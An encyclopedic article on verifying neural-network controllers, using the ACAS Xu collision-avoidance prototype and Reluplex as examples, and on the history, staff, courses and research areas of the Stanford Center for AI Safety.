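# The Stanford Center for AI Safety and the verification of autonomous systems

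## What it means to verify an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless car, a drone or a planetary rover, that senses its surroundings and chooses its actions with little or no human direction. Verifying such a system means establishing that it obeys stated safety rules, ideally before anyone's life depends on it. Verification is well established for conventional hardware and software. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that use mathematical proof to check their products. Verification is harder when part of the machine is a neural network, because the network's behavior comes from training on data rather than from written instructions. The Stanford Center for AI Safety grew out of work on this problem.

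ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined a prototype that uses neural networks to choose the maneuver. The prototype takes in the distance to another aircraft (the "intruder"), the direction in which it lies, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then issues one of five advisories to its own aircraft (the "ownship"): a weak or strong left turn, a weak or strong right turn, or "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is necessary. One simple rule for such a system is that it must never report clear of conflict when an intruder is close ahead and approaching.

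### From a sentence to a specification

No computer can check that sentence as it stands, because "close" and "ahead" have no fixed meaning. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do over a stated range of inputs, and writing one means putting numbers in place of the words. Katz and colleagues chose these:

| Input | Range that the rule covers | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
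| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | about 460 to 550 meters |
| Direction of the intruder from the ownship's nose | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead |
| Intruder's heading relative to the ownship's | 3.10 radians or more | almost exactly opposite |
| Speed of the ownship | 980 feet per second or more | about 670 miles per hour or more |
| Speed of the intruder | 960 feet per second or more | about 655 miles per hour or more |

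The networks give every advisory a score, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest one. The rule therefore requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score for any combination of inputs inside those five ranges. A counterexample would be a specific input inside the ranges for which "clear of conflict" does score lowest, which would violate the specification.

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, put rules of this kind into a general form. Write f for the network, X for the set of inputs that the rule covers, and Y for the set of acceptable outputs. The specification is then

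x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

or in words, "if the input belongs to X, the output belongs to Y". A counterexample is any x in X whose output falls outside Y.

Other specifications concern what happens over time. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines the absence of a near mid-air collision as a condition on a whole flight. Two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. No single output of a network can satisfy or violate that condition, since it depends on where both aircraft go.

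NASA's guidance for systems engineers defines verification as showing that a product complies with its written requirements, whether by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. Validation is showing that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. A product can pass verification but fail validation if its requirements are wrong. Formal verification is a narrower term that means proving mathematically that a model of the system meets its specification for every allowed input. Validation can use any kind of evidence, including proof. Stanford University's course *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* covers searching for failures, estimating their probability, and formal methods.

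### Why testing and code review fall short

The ACAS Xu prototype uses ReLU networks, which are stacks of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, then adds the results and a constant. If the sum is positive, the unit passes it on unchanged; otherwise it passes on zero. This function, max(0, x), is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs fit a set of examples.

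Katz and colleagues illustrate the idea with a toy network that has one input, x, and two hidden units. One unit computes max(0, x), the other computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. For an input of 3 the units give 3 and 0, and for an input of −3 they give 0 and 3. The output is 3 both times because the network computes the absolute value of x, a function whose graph is two straight lines meeting at zero. A large ReLU network also computes a function made of linear pieces, but with many more pieces and in more dimensions.

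Testing such a network means running it on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. Each ACAS Xu network has five continuous inputs. Trying 1,000 values of each would take 10¹⁵ runs and still leave gaps between the values. A computer can store only a finite set of values, but five 32-bit inputs still allow about 10⁴⁸ combinations. Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues consider these insufficient to prove that a continuous network has no faults.

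A system can fail on inputs that fall in the gaps between those tested. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the example of a function that returns its input unchanged and is required to return at least 1 for any input within 0.1 of 1. Tests at 1, 1.05 and 1.1 all pass, but an input of 0.99 fails. The failure is easy to find in this example, but nobody can see where to look in a trained network, and researchers have repeatedly found networks whose output changes from right to wrong after a slight change to the input.

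Engineers can also check ordinary software by reading the program. A hand-written avoidance program might contain a line that orders a turn whenever an intruder comes within 2,000 feet, and a reviewer could find that line and question it. An ACAS Xu network has no such line, but six hidden layers of 50 units each, with about 13,000 weights that do not correspond to ideas like "close" or "ahead". Wing compares a deep network to a complex structure of if-then-else statements that a human programmer would probably never write.

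### Asking for the failure

Proof covers the inputs that testing misses by treating inputs as unknowns, as in school algebra, instead of trying values one by one. Katz and colleagues used an SMT solver for this. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", which Barrett and Tinelli (2018), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, define as the problem of determining whether a logical formula is satisfiable with respect to some theory. For neural networks, the relevant theory is arithmetic. An engineer gives the solver conditions on unknown numbers, such as x + y = 10, x > 7 and y > 4, and the solver decides whether any numbers meet them all. No numbers meet these three, because x > 7 and y > 4 make x + y greater than 11.

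A specification is a claim about every input in a range, but a solver searches for one set of numbers. The engineer therefore uses the solver to search for a failure, meaning an input in the range that gives an unacceptable output. The specification holds exactly when no such input exists. For the close-ahead rule, a failure must meet three conditions: the five inputs lie within the ranges in the table, the scores follow from the inputs through the network's weights and units, and the score for clear of conflict is the lowest.

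The answer SAT, for "satisfiable", means that such an encounter exists. The solver supplies its input values, and anyone can confirm the failure by running the network on them. UNSAT means that no such encounter exists, so the rule holds at every point in the range, including those no test would have visited. Newcomers often reverse the two labels because SAT sounds like a pass.

The toy network shows how a solver can reach UNSAT without trying inputs. If the rule is that an input between −1 and 1 never gives an output above 1, the query is to find an x in that range with an output above 1. If x is zero or positive, the output is x, so x would have to exceed 1, which the range forbids. If x is negative, the output is −x, so x would have to be below −1, which the range also forbids. These cases cover every input, so the answer is UNSAT. If the rule sets the limit at 0.9 instead, the answer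 is SAT, with x = 0.95 as one counterexample. A case split divides a query by assuming that a unit is either active (passing its sum on) or inactive (passing on zero). The number of possible splits grows very fast with the number of units, and the Reluplex algorithm is fast largely because it avoids most of them.

### How far to trust the answer

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always returns a proof or a counterexample when given enough time.

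Many verifiers give up completeness to gain speed. One fast method, bound propagation, calculates limits on a network's values layer by layer. In the toy network, inputs between −1 and 1 give each of the two hidden units a value between 0 and 1, so the method calculates that their sum lies between 0 and 2. This proves that the output never exceeds 2. But the true maximum is 1, because the two units are never both active. Bound propagation doesn't account for that connection, so it cannot prove that the output stays at or below 1, and the verifier should return "unknown".

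Soundness matters more than completeness for safety work because a false proof is a hazard, while an "unknown" result is only an inconvenience. Katz and colleagues proved that checking ReLU networks is an NP-complete problem. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, so even a complete verifier may take too long to be useful. The Reluplex algorithm is mathematically sound, but its implementation uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness.

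### The network, the closed loop and the deployed system

People use the word "safe" for the network alone, for the vehicle in closed loop, and for the deployed system in the world. Evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others.

The close-ahead rule concerns only the network, and covers a single set of inputs and a single advisory. Katz and colleagues obtained UNSAT for it on every network they checked. This matters because a network that failed the rule would be alarming, but it establishes little about whether the aircraft will collide. At the speeds in the table, the two aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they close a gap of 1,800 feet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the ownship's heading by 3 degrees per second. Even if executed perfectly, it would move the ownship only about 20 feet to the side in that time, and a near mid-air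 collision is defined by a separation of 500 feet. If the aircraft are at the same height, safety therefore depends on what the network advised much earlier.

Answering that question requires analyzing the closed loop, meaning the controller together with the vehicle and surroundings, whose response changes the controller's next input. When the aircraft turns in response to an advisory, the geometry of the encounter changes, and a second later the network receives new numbers and may change its advice. Bak and Tran (2022) point out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that checking rules about single decisions, such as the close-ahead rule, cannot prove the system safe, because a safety proof has to include how the aircraft responds to turn commands.

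Verification also requires assumptions about everything outside the network. Bak and Tran assume that both aircraft fly at constant speed, that the intruder flies straight, that the sensors are free of error, and that the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately. They call many of these assumptions fairly strong, but justify them on the grounds that a collision-avoidance system should at least be safe under ideal conditions. A collision under ideal conditions is therefore a serious finding, but a proof of safety under them doesn't establish that the system is safe when an intruder turns or a pilot hesitates.

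A deployed system has to cope with noisy sensors, unpredictable people, and an onboard computer that may not do arithmetic exactly as the verifier assumed. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) addresses the arithmetic problem, which means that a guarantee about the network as modeled may not hold for the network as deployed. For road vehicles, the surroundings are even harder to specify. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) observe that for a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the features of the environment that a model should contain. Hardware verification usually handles this by letting the model include more behavior than can really occur, so that a proof errs on the side of caution. Seshia et al. expect that in traffic this would produce too many spurious failures for verification to be useful.

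Some rules are difficult to write down precisely. Any driver understands "Do not hit a pedestrian," but a proof about a camera-based network would need a mathematical definition of which images contain a pedestrian. Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behavior of the whole vehicle instead, for example a minimum distance from any object, and leaving the image-recognition component without an exact specification. The rule is then easier to write, but the proof is harder because it has to cover the whole vehicle. According to Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), formal verification requires too much computation for problems of that size, which is one reason designers of autonomous vehicles rely on simulation.

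A proof covers only the model and specification given to the verifier. Wing expresses this with the formula E, M ⊨ P, which means that the system M has the property P in the environment E. People write the descriptions of all three, and if any description is wrong, the machine can be unsafe even though the proof is valid.

The close-ahead rule has this kind of gap. The networks measure the intruder's relative heading from −π to π radians, and the two ends of that scale meet at exactly head-on. The range "3.10 or more" includes headings up to about 2.4 degrees off head-on to one side. An intruder one degree off to the other side has a relative heading of about −3.12, which is outside the range, so the UNSAT answers don't cover it.

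## How the Stanford center began and what it works on

Proving the close-ahead rule required knowing what a collision-avoidance system should do and how to turn that into a query for a solver. At Stanford, Mykel Kochenderfer knew the aircraft system, and Clark Barrett and David Dill knew the solvers. All three helped write *Reluplex*.

Kochenderfer worked on aircraft collision avoidance at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory before joining Stanford's faculty in 2013. According to Stanford HAI's profile *Mykel Kochenderfer*, that work led to ACAS X, an international standard for aircraft with and without pilots, of which ACAS Xu is one version. Barrett came to Stanford from New York University in 2016 with a background in SMT and in proving computer hardware correct, according to Stanford University's faculty page *Clark Barrett*. Dill worked on the theory of formal verification and its application to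 system designs.

The ACAS Xu networks suited a first attempt at joining the two fields because they were small by modern standards, lives could depend on them, and a colleague could explain what good advice looked like. Intel Labs, the chipmaker's research arm, sponsored the verification work. Its researchers also collaborated with the Stanford team and hoped to extend the solver to networks with other kinds of units.

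The center apparently followed in 2018. *Timeline of AI safety* reports a search that found no launch announcement but did find an archived copy of the center's website from October 25, 2018. *Mykel Kochenderfer*, a profile on the third-party site Coursalytics, also dates Kochenderfer's co-directorship from 2018. The earliest dated evidence from Stanford itself is from March 2019, when Adams's *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* named the center as a partner of the new institute. The Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit that publishes the *AI Safety Newsletter*, is a different organization.

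### The founders' argument

The Stanford Center for AI Safety's team consisted of four professors and their research groups, according to an early, undated program for corporate members. The professors were Barrett, Dill, Kochenderfer and Dorsa Sadigh, who designs algorithms for autonomous systems that interact with people. Anthony Corso, first author of the survey of black-box safety validation, was the executive director. The center's mission was to find rigorous ways of making AI systems safe and of showing that people can rely on them, so that society could adopt them successfully.

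Dill also co-authored a white paper for the center, which is called SAFE for short. The founders argued that the center was needed because manufacturing, transportation, aerospace and healthcare increasingly rely on AI. Researchers understand the algorithms that train these systems quite well, but the trained systems are very hard to reason about. The founders considered this unsatisfactory for components of safety-critical machines.

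The ACAS Xu networks are an example of what they meant, because no reviewer can read the networks' weights as rules. The argument doesn't require the AI to be very capable or to have goals of its own. It applies to a network of 300 hidden units, and would still apply if nobody ever built a more powerful one.

The program divided the research into three topics. The first, formal techniques, covered specification, verification, the automatic generation of test cases, and adversarial robustness, which is a system's ability to withstand small input changes chosen to fool it. A proof does not require resolving the founders' difficulty. Katz and colleagues, for example, obtained their UNSAT answers without explaining what any unit in the networks was for. The second topic, transparency, addressed the difficulty directly through explanation, accountability, fairness, and the diagnosis and repair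 of faults. The third, learning and control, dealt with how to build the system and included safe exploration, in which a machine learns by trial and error without taking dangerous actions.

Among the founders, Barrett and Dill worked on formal techniques, and Kochenderfer and Sadigh worked on decisions and control. None of the four listed fairness or explanation as a specialty, so transparency was probably more an ambition than an established line of work at that stage.

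*Timeline of AI safety* describes the center as Stanford's closest counterpart to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016 under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The comparison is loose for the early years. The Berkeley center aimed to ensure that AI systems benefit humans, which raises the problem of what people want. The Stanford program mostly assumed that designers knew what they wanted from an aircraft or a car, and concentrated on how to state those requirements precisely and check that the system met them.

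### What the center added

The faculty of the Stanford Center for AI Safety grew well before its program changed. By about 2024 the center listed 15 professors, including a legal scholar, a professor of medicine concerned with epidemiology and existential risks (risks to humanity's survival), and several specialists in fairness or language. Its mission and three topics were still the same, word for word.

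The center's mission and vision had both changed by February 2026. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026) gives the mission as leading "research, education, and policy" so that AI systems are safe, trustworthy and beneficial for humanity. The vision now includes alignment with human values, a phrase absent from the early program. The older mission still appears on an events page, Stanford University's *Center of AI Safety (SAFE)*.

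Barrett and Kochenderfer now direct the center with Grace Gao, who works on navigation, and Kiana Jafari is executive director. The overview lists 16 faculty affiliates, including Dill and Sadigh.

The overview lists five research areas. In September 2026, the home page of the Stanford Center for AI Safety also listed five, but not the same five. The table matches the newer areas to the original topics by subject, although the areas overlap.

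| Early program | Home page (September 2026) | *Executive Overview* (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal techniques | Formal methods | Verification, validation and assurance |
| Learning and control | Learning and control | Autonomous and safety-critical systems |
| Transparency | Transparency | Part of "Trustworthy AI, governance and policy" |
| None | AI governance and policy | Trustworthy AI, governance and policy |
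| None | Human-AI interaction | Human-AI collaboration and oversight |
| None | None | Foundation model safety |

The home page keeps the original three topics and adds two. Only the overview has an area for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots. The center studies how foundation models fail, how to align them, how they respond to hostile inputs, and how to deploy them safely.

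The center wrote the overview for prospective corporate members and cites its expertise in foundation models as one reason to join. The overview may therefore make this newer work look more prominent than it is in the center's laboratories.

Barrett has also written that existential risk, which the early program did not mention, is one of the aspects of AI safety the center cares about. The statement appears in *Clark Barrett*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Asked for relevant research, Barrett named techniques for understanding, decomposing and explaining complex AI systems. These techniques address a problem close to the founders' original complaint about systems that people cannot reason about.

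### Where the work is concentrated

The students' descriptions of their own research are a better guide to the balance of the center's work. The October 2026 version of the center's *Our People* page lists 39 graduate students, nearly all with a short description of their research. Most of them work on robots, vehicles, navigation, control or verification. Four work on alignment or language models, and four work on navigation for the Moon. A few more study foundation models inside robots and other autonomous machines. The descriptions are only a few words long and some may be out of date, but that would not explain such a large imbalance.

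Stanford University's *Research* page lists four flagship projects, none specifically about language models. One is a framework for assessing whether an organization uses AI responsibly. Another looks for "error pockets", groups of images with a common theme on which different vision models disagree. A third uses neural networks to map places ranging from dense cities to extraterrestrial terrain, and develops ways for a vehicle to navigate safely even when the map contains errors.

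The remaining project comes closest to the founders' original work. It trains a controller for an autonomous vehicle together with a certificate, which is a second neural network that gives every state of the vehicle a number. To see how a certificate can guarantee safety, suppose that the number meets these conditions:

- it is below 1 in every state where the vehicle may start;
- it is 1 or more in every unsafe state;
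- it falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the vehicle reaches its goal;
- it never goes below some lower limit.

A vehicle whose number starts below 1 can then never enter an unsafe state on its way to the goal, because the number would have to rise. It must also reach the goal eventually, because the number cannot keep falling forever. The researchers use Marabou, a general-purpose verifier for neural networks, to search for a state in which a condition fails. If it finds one, they feed that counterexample back into training and try again.

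Unlike the close-ahead rule, this guarantee covers the closed loop, but only as the researchers modeled it. If a real car skids where the modeled car would have turned, the number can rise.

The center's outside contacts seem to be changing faster than its students' subjects, judging by its annual meetings. The agenda in Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Annual Meeting 2025* listed September keynotes from the driverless-taxi company Waymo and the chipmaker Nvidia, and an industry talk from Torc, which develops self-driving trucks. The program for October 5, 2026, in Stanford Center for AI Safety's *SAFE Annual Meeting 2026* listed speakers from Anthropic and Cohere, which build language models, and from Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab. Two speaker lists are weak evidence of a change in direction. The 2025 meeting also had a poster on stress-testing AI with reinforcement learning, and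 Kochenderfer's keynote, "How do we know it is safe?", still opened the 2026 program.

Kochenderfer treats language models as another case for validation, but "safe" means something different for them. In a 2025 Stanford University interview, *Advancing responsible AI in high-stakes environments*, Kochenderfer explained that safety in aviation is defined physically, essentially as keeping metal from hitting metal. A chatbot should explain why striking flint with a knife makes a spark, but not give detailed instructions for a bomb. Engineers can measure a miss distance in feet but have no comparable unit for how dangerous an answer is. This makes the specification harder to write, even if some of the methods for finding failures also work for language models.

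Barrett's work has also shifted. The founders started by using solvers to check neural networks, but Barrett now works on AI-assisted formal verification, in which AI helps produce proofs about software. Barrett spoke about verifiable code generation at the 2025 meeting.

The center's leadership was unchanged in October 2026, but its list of affiliates had grown from 16 to 18. The new affiliates are Rob Reich, who works on the social ethics of technology, and Paul Edwards, who directs a program on science, technology and society. Both strengthen the policy side of the center.

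### Teaching

The *Executive Overview* lists 13 courses, eight of which concern navigation, robots, control, decisions under uncertainty or validation. Several, such as *State Estimation and Filtering*, are standard engineering subjects. *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* and *Introduction to AI Safety* deal most directly with AI safety, but they have little in common.

Sydney Katz, who is not the Katz who co-wrote *Reluplex*, teaches *Validation of Safety Critical Systems*. In the interview, Kochenderfer called it the first course of its kind at Stanford. Students work with simulations, but according to the Stanford University course description, they first learn to fit a model to data, check whether the model is good enough, and write down the property the system should have. They then learn to search for failures, and study formal methods last.

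This order makes sense because a mistake in the model affects everything that follows. Kochenderfer warned in the interview that a coarse or unrealistic model can lead engineers to grossly underestimate or overestimate a system's safety. No number of simulations can guarantee that nothing is missing from the model, so simulation can only help build a case that the system is safe.

Kochenderfer, Katz and others also wrote a textbook, *Algorithms for Validation*, which MIT Press published in 2026. Kochenderfer said the book grew out of a worry that people would come to depend on AI systems before they properly understood them.

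Max Lamparth teaches *Introduction to AI Safety*, which focuses more on language models and human values. In Stanford's autumn 2025 schedule, the second week covered reward functions and human preferences, including how designers tell a learning system what to aim for and how the result can differ from what people want. Later sessions covered interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), attempts to make models misbehave, and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check). Guest speakers included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Transluce. Katz gave a guest lecture on validation, and a single session covered both formal methods and safe interaction between people and AI.

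A student could therefore take the introductory course and spend less than one session on the subject the center grew out of. In the validation course, the student would work on air traffic control and self-driving cars, where designers can usually say what counts as a failure.

By October 2026 the Stanford Center for AI Safety also listed the course *Governing Artificial Intelligence: Law, Policy, and Institutions*, which was not in the February overview. Reich is one of the course's four instructors.

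## ACAS Xu: replacing a collision-avoidance table with neural networks

The networks that Katz and colleagues checked imitate a table of numbers that engineers had computed to decide when an unmanned aircraft should turn away from another aircraft. The table was too large for the computers that many aircraft carry, and the networks were meant to give the same advice using far less memory.

### From written rules to a computed table

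Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must carry an older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Congress required it in the United States after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 killed 226 people. As Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) explain in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, TCAS projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and estimates how soon and how closely they will pass. If both the time and the distance are small, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to react. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest rate of climb or descent that gives enough, and it never advises a turn.

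Engineers added many more rules over the years to cope with noisy sensors, slow pilots and encounters with several aircraft. By 2010 nobody knew the justification for some of them, according to the Lincoln Laboratory report *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010).

The rules also relied on pilots following TCAS's advice. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, TCAS advised one aircraft to climb and another to descend. The pilot who should have climbed followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead, and the aircraft collided. Reversing the other aircraft's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow it.

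ACAS X replaces the rules with a table. Engineers supply a model of how aircraft and pilots behave and a penalty for each undesirable event, and a computer works out the best advice for every situation in the model. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, is overseeing a move from TCAS to ACAS Xa, the version for crewed aircraft. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns.

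### Weighing collisions against needless alerts

The calculation treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices with partly random results. A state describes the encounter at one moment, including the positions and speeds of the aircraft. The actions are the possible advisories, including no alert. For each state and action, the model gives the probability of every state that could come next. It assigns a very large penalty to a near mid-air collision, a small one to an alert, and an extra one to reversing an earlier advisory.

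The best action is the one with the lowest expected cost, counting everything that may follow. Write Q(s, a) for the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then choosing as well as possible. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Here C is the immediate cost and P is the probability that s′ is the next state. The sum is over all possible next states, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available in each.

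Each cost depends on costs one step later, so the computer starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards, a method called dynamic programming. Suppose a near collision costs 1,000 and an alert costs 1. In one state just before the aircraft meet, giving no alert leads to a near collision 1% of the time, for an expected cost of 10. Advising a climb reduces the risk to 0.2%, for an expected cost of 2, plus 1 for the alert. The computer therefore selects the climb and records 3 as the cost of that state.

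In a state one step earlier, if the system stays silent, the aircraft have a 25% chance of entering the dangerous state and are otherwise safe. The expected penalty for silence is 0.75, which is lower than the penalty for any alert, so the best advice is to wait.

Kochenderfer and colleagues found delays of this kind in their computed logic. When two aircraft are at nearly the same height, it can be better to wait until it is clearer which will end up above the other. The delays surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because its rules include none.

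The advice depends heavily on the model. In a simplified model where pilots take exactly five seconds to respond, the best policy is never to alert in the last five seconds, since an alert could no longer help. The full ACAS X model allows for a wide range of response times. In simulations by Kochenderfer and colleagues, ACAS X reduced collision risk by 47% and alerts by 40% compared with TCAS. But it issued 38% more advisories during approaches to parallel runways, which the model did not explicitly represent.

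Imperfect sensors can never determine the exact state, which makes the problem a *partially observable* Markov decision process. ACAS X computes its table as though the state were certain, then allows for sensor error in flight. Every second, it estimates the probabilities of various possible states, looks up their scores and averages the scores for each advisory, weighted by those probabilities. The table therefore needs a score for every advisory, not just the name of the best one.

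### Inputs, advisories and scores

The ACAS Xu table for horizontal maneuvers uses seven inputs, which Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) list in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.

| Input | Role in the encounter |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | How far apart the aircraft are horizontally |
| Angle to the intruder | Where it lies relative to the ownship's nose |
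| Intruder's relative heading | Which way it is flying compared with the ownship |
| Speed of the ownship | With the headings, determines how fast the aircraft approach |
| Speed of the intruder | The same |
| Time until loss of vertical separation | How soon the aircraft will be too close in height |
| Previous advisory | Keeps successive advisories consistent |

The networks output a score for each of the five advisories. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second, half the rate of a strong one. In the networks that Katz and colleagues checked, scores are costs, so the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The 2018 paper uses the opposite convention.

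### Why two gigabytes was too much

To make a finite table, engineers chose a limited set of values for each input. The 120 million combinations of these values have five scores each, so the table holds 600 million numbers and takes up 2.4 GB at four bytes per number. Engineers had already made it 180 times smaller than the full output of dynamic programming, which took up hundreds of gigabytes, by removing states where the scores varied smoothly.

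Modern computers can easily hold 2.4 GB, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues therefore wanted the logic to run on older equipment, and estimated that anything under 120 MB would fit. Newer equipment still has limited memory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 512 MB for the latest variants of GE Aerospace's flight management computer.

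### Training a network to copy the table

In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues compared two ways to shrink the table. The first, "origami compression", finds parts of the table that nearly repeat or mirror one another and stores them only once. The second is a single ReLU network that calculates the five scores from the seven inputs. They trained the network on the table's scores for all 120 million states.

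Training normally reduces the average squared difference between a network's outputs and the targets. Here, the two best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can reverse their order. The researchers therefore increased the penalty when the network overestimated the score of the best advisory (lower scores are better) or underestimated the score of any other. This raised the share of the table's turning advisories that the network reproduced from 72–74% to 90–94%.

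They then tested each version in more than 1.5 million simulated encounters, weighted by likelihood. The table below gives results for the original table, the most and least exact origami versions, and the network.

| Version | Size | States where the best advisory changed | Near mid-air collisions per million encounters | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 2.4 GB | None | 154.6 | 55.5% |
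| Origami, most exact | 813 MB | 0.34% | 154.5 | 55.5% |
| Origami, least exact | 173 MB | 11.61% | 155.4 | 62.6% |
| Neural network | 2.4 MB | 2.07% | 127.2 | 53.1% |

Even the smallest origami version exceeded 120 MB. The network was a thousand times smaller than the original table and had 18% fewer near mid-air collisions.

The network can outperform the table it copies because the table has gaps between its entries. When an encounter falls between entries, the table uses the nearest one, so its advice changes in jumps. The network's scores vary smoothly, which led to earlier alerts in some encounters. Julian and colleagues cautioned that their simulations focused on near misses, so the reduction in alerts might not hold across a broader range of encounters.

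### From one network to 45

Calculating scores with the single network took about 50 times as long as looking them up in the table. This would have been too slow on old hardware, because the system may have to handle 30 intruders at once, with several possible states for each, and has one second between advisories.

Julian and colleagues solved this in the 2018 paper by splitting the table among 45 small networks. The table has nine values for the time until loss of vertical separation and five for the previous advisory, and they trained one network for each combination. In flight, the system uses those two inputs to select a network and gives it the other five inputs. Only one small network runs for each state, so the calculation takes slightly less time than the original table lookup.

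For the version that Katz and colleagues verified, with its six hidden layers of 50 units (the 2018 paper describes layers of 45), the exact size follows from counting the weights and constants:

- The connections from the five inputs to the first hidden layer have 250 weights, and the layer has 50 constants, for a total of 300.
- Each of the five connections between hidden layers needs 2,500 weights and 50 constants, for a total of 12,750.
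- The output layer needs 250 weights and 5 constants, for a total of 255.

Each network therefore has 13,305 parameters, and all 45 together have 598,725. At four bytes per parameter, the 45 networks occupy about 2.4 MB, almost exactly the same as the single large network.

The first set of small networks was less safe than the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, it led to 185 near mid-air collisions per million encounters, compared with 147 for an updated version of the table. It also reversed its advice more often. The researchers traced part of the problem to a penalty that the table applies to "clear of conflict" when an alert is under way and the aircraft are still due to pass within 4,000 feet. The penalty starts abruptly at that boundary, and small networks reproduce sudden jumps poorly. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's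 output, which lowered the rate to 156 per million.

The other problem came from the researchers' own training method. Designers tune the table by adding costs to its scores during use. The special penalty in training had widened the gap between the best advisory and the rest, so these costs no longer changed the networks' advice as intended. Once the researchers included the costs when working out the best advisory for training, near mid-air collisions fell to 145 per million. This rate differed from the table's by about 1%, which may be chance, so the networks are best described as matching the table on this measure. The networks still reversed their advice more often than the table, at 3.1% compared with 2.7%.

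### How well the networks match the table

Overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most, because most states require no maneuver. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the 45 networks with ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of states where the tables gave "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of states where the tables advised a turn.

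Some of this disagreement may come from differences between the tables. Boniol and colleagues used five tables of about 90 million states each, whereas the training table had 120 million states in total. A different advisory also doesn't necessarily cause a collision. The least exact origami version changed the best advisory in almost 12% of states and produced more alerts, but its collision rate was about the same as the original's. Still, 57% agreement is far too low to treat the networks as interchangeable with the five tables.

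Researchers have since proposed ways to save memory without changing the advice. Christensen and colleagues combine a network with a small table of the states it gets wrong. They tested this on simplified collision-avoidance systems, where the networks alone were right for at least 97% of the data. The combination matches the original table at every entry, but it is not guaranteed to be right between entries.

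Boniol and colleagues store the tables as binary decision diagrams instead of using a neural network. These diagrams are like flowcharts of yes-or-no questions in which identical branches share storage. They give the same advisory as the tables for every entry, but do not keep the scores that ACAS X averages when the state is uncertain.

### What the standard uses, and where ACAS Xu stands

Katz and colleagues describe the 45 networks as an early prototype. The networks were not part of a certified aircraft system, and the 2018 paper called the use of neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics unprecedented.

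The American standard for ACAS Xu is RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), which runs to 1,935 pages. Its European counterpart is EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standard (MOPS) for ACAS Xu* (2020). The controller developed by RTCA's committee takes its advisories from lookup tables, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), which calls the 45 networks an alternative design. A proof or counterexample for the networks is therefore a result about a research prototype, not the published design.

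The full system also advises more kinds of maneuver than the prototype. It can advise a vertical maneuver, a horizontal one or both together, according to NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Integration in the National Airspace System (NAS) Project*. The 45 networks cover only horizontal maneuvers.

ACAS Xu has a published standard, but in 2026 it still seems to be mainly at the testing stage. Reliable Robotics flew remotely piloted aircraft with ACAS Xu technology around Hollister Municipal Airport in California, as Daleo reports in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Help FAA Test ACAS X*. The FAA is using data from the flights to develop certification standards for unmanned aircraft over 55 pounds, which its rules for small drones do not cover. The data will also support RTCA's work on standards, according to AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing*.

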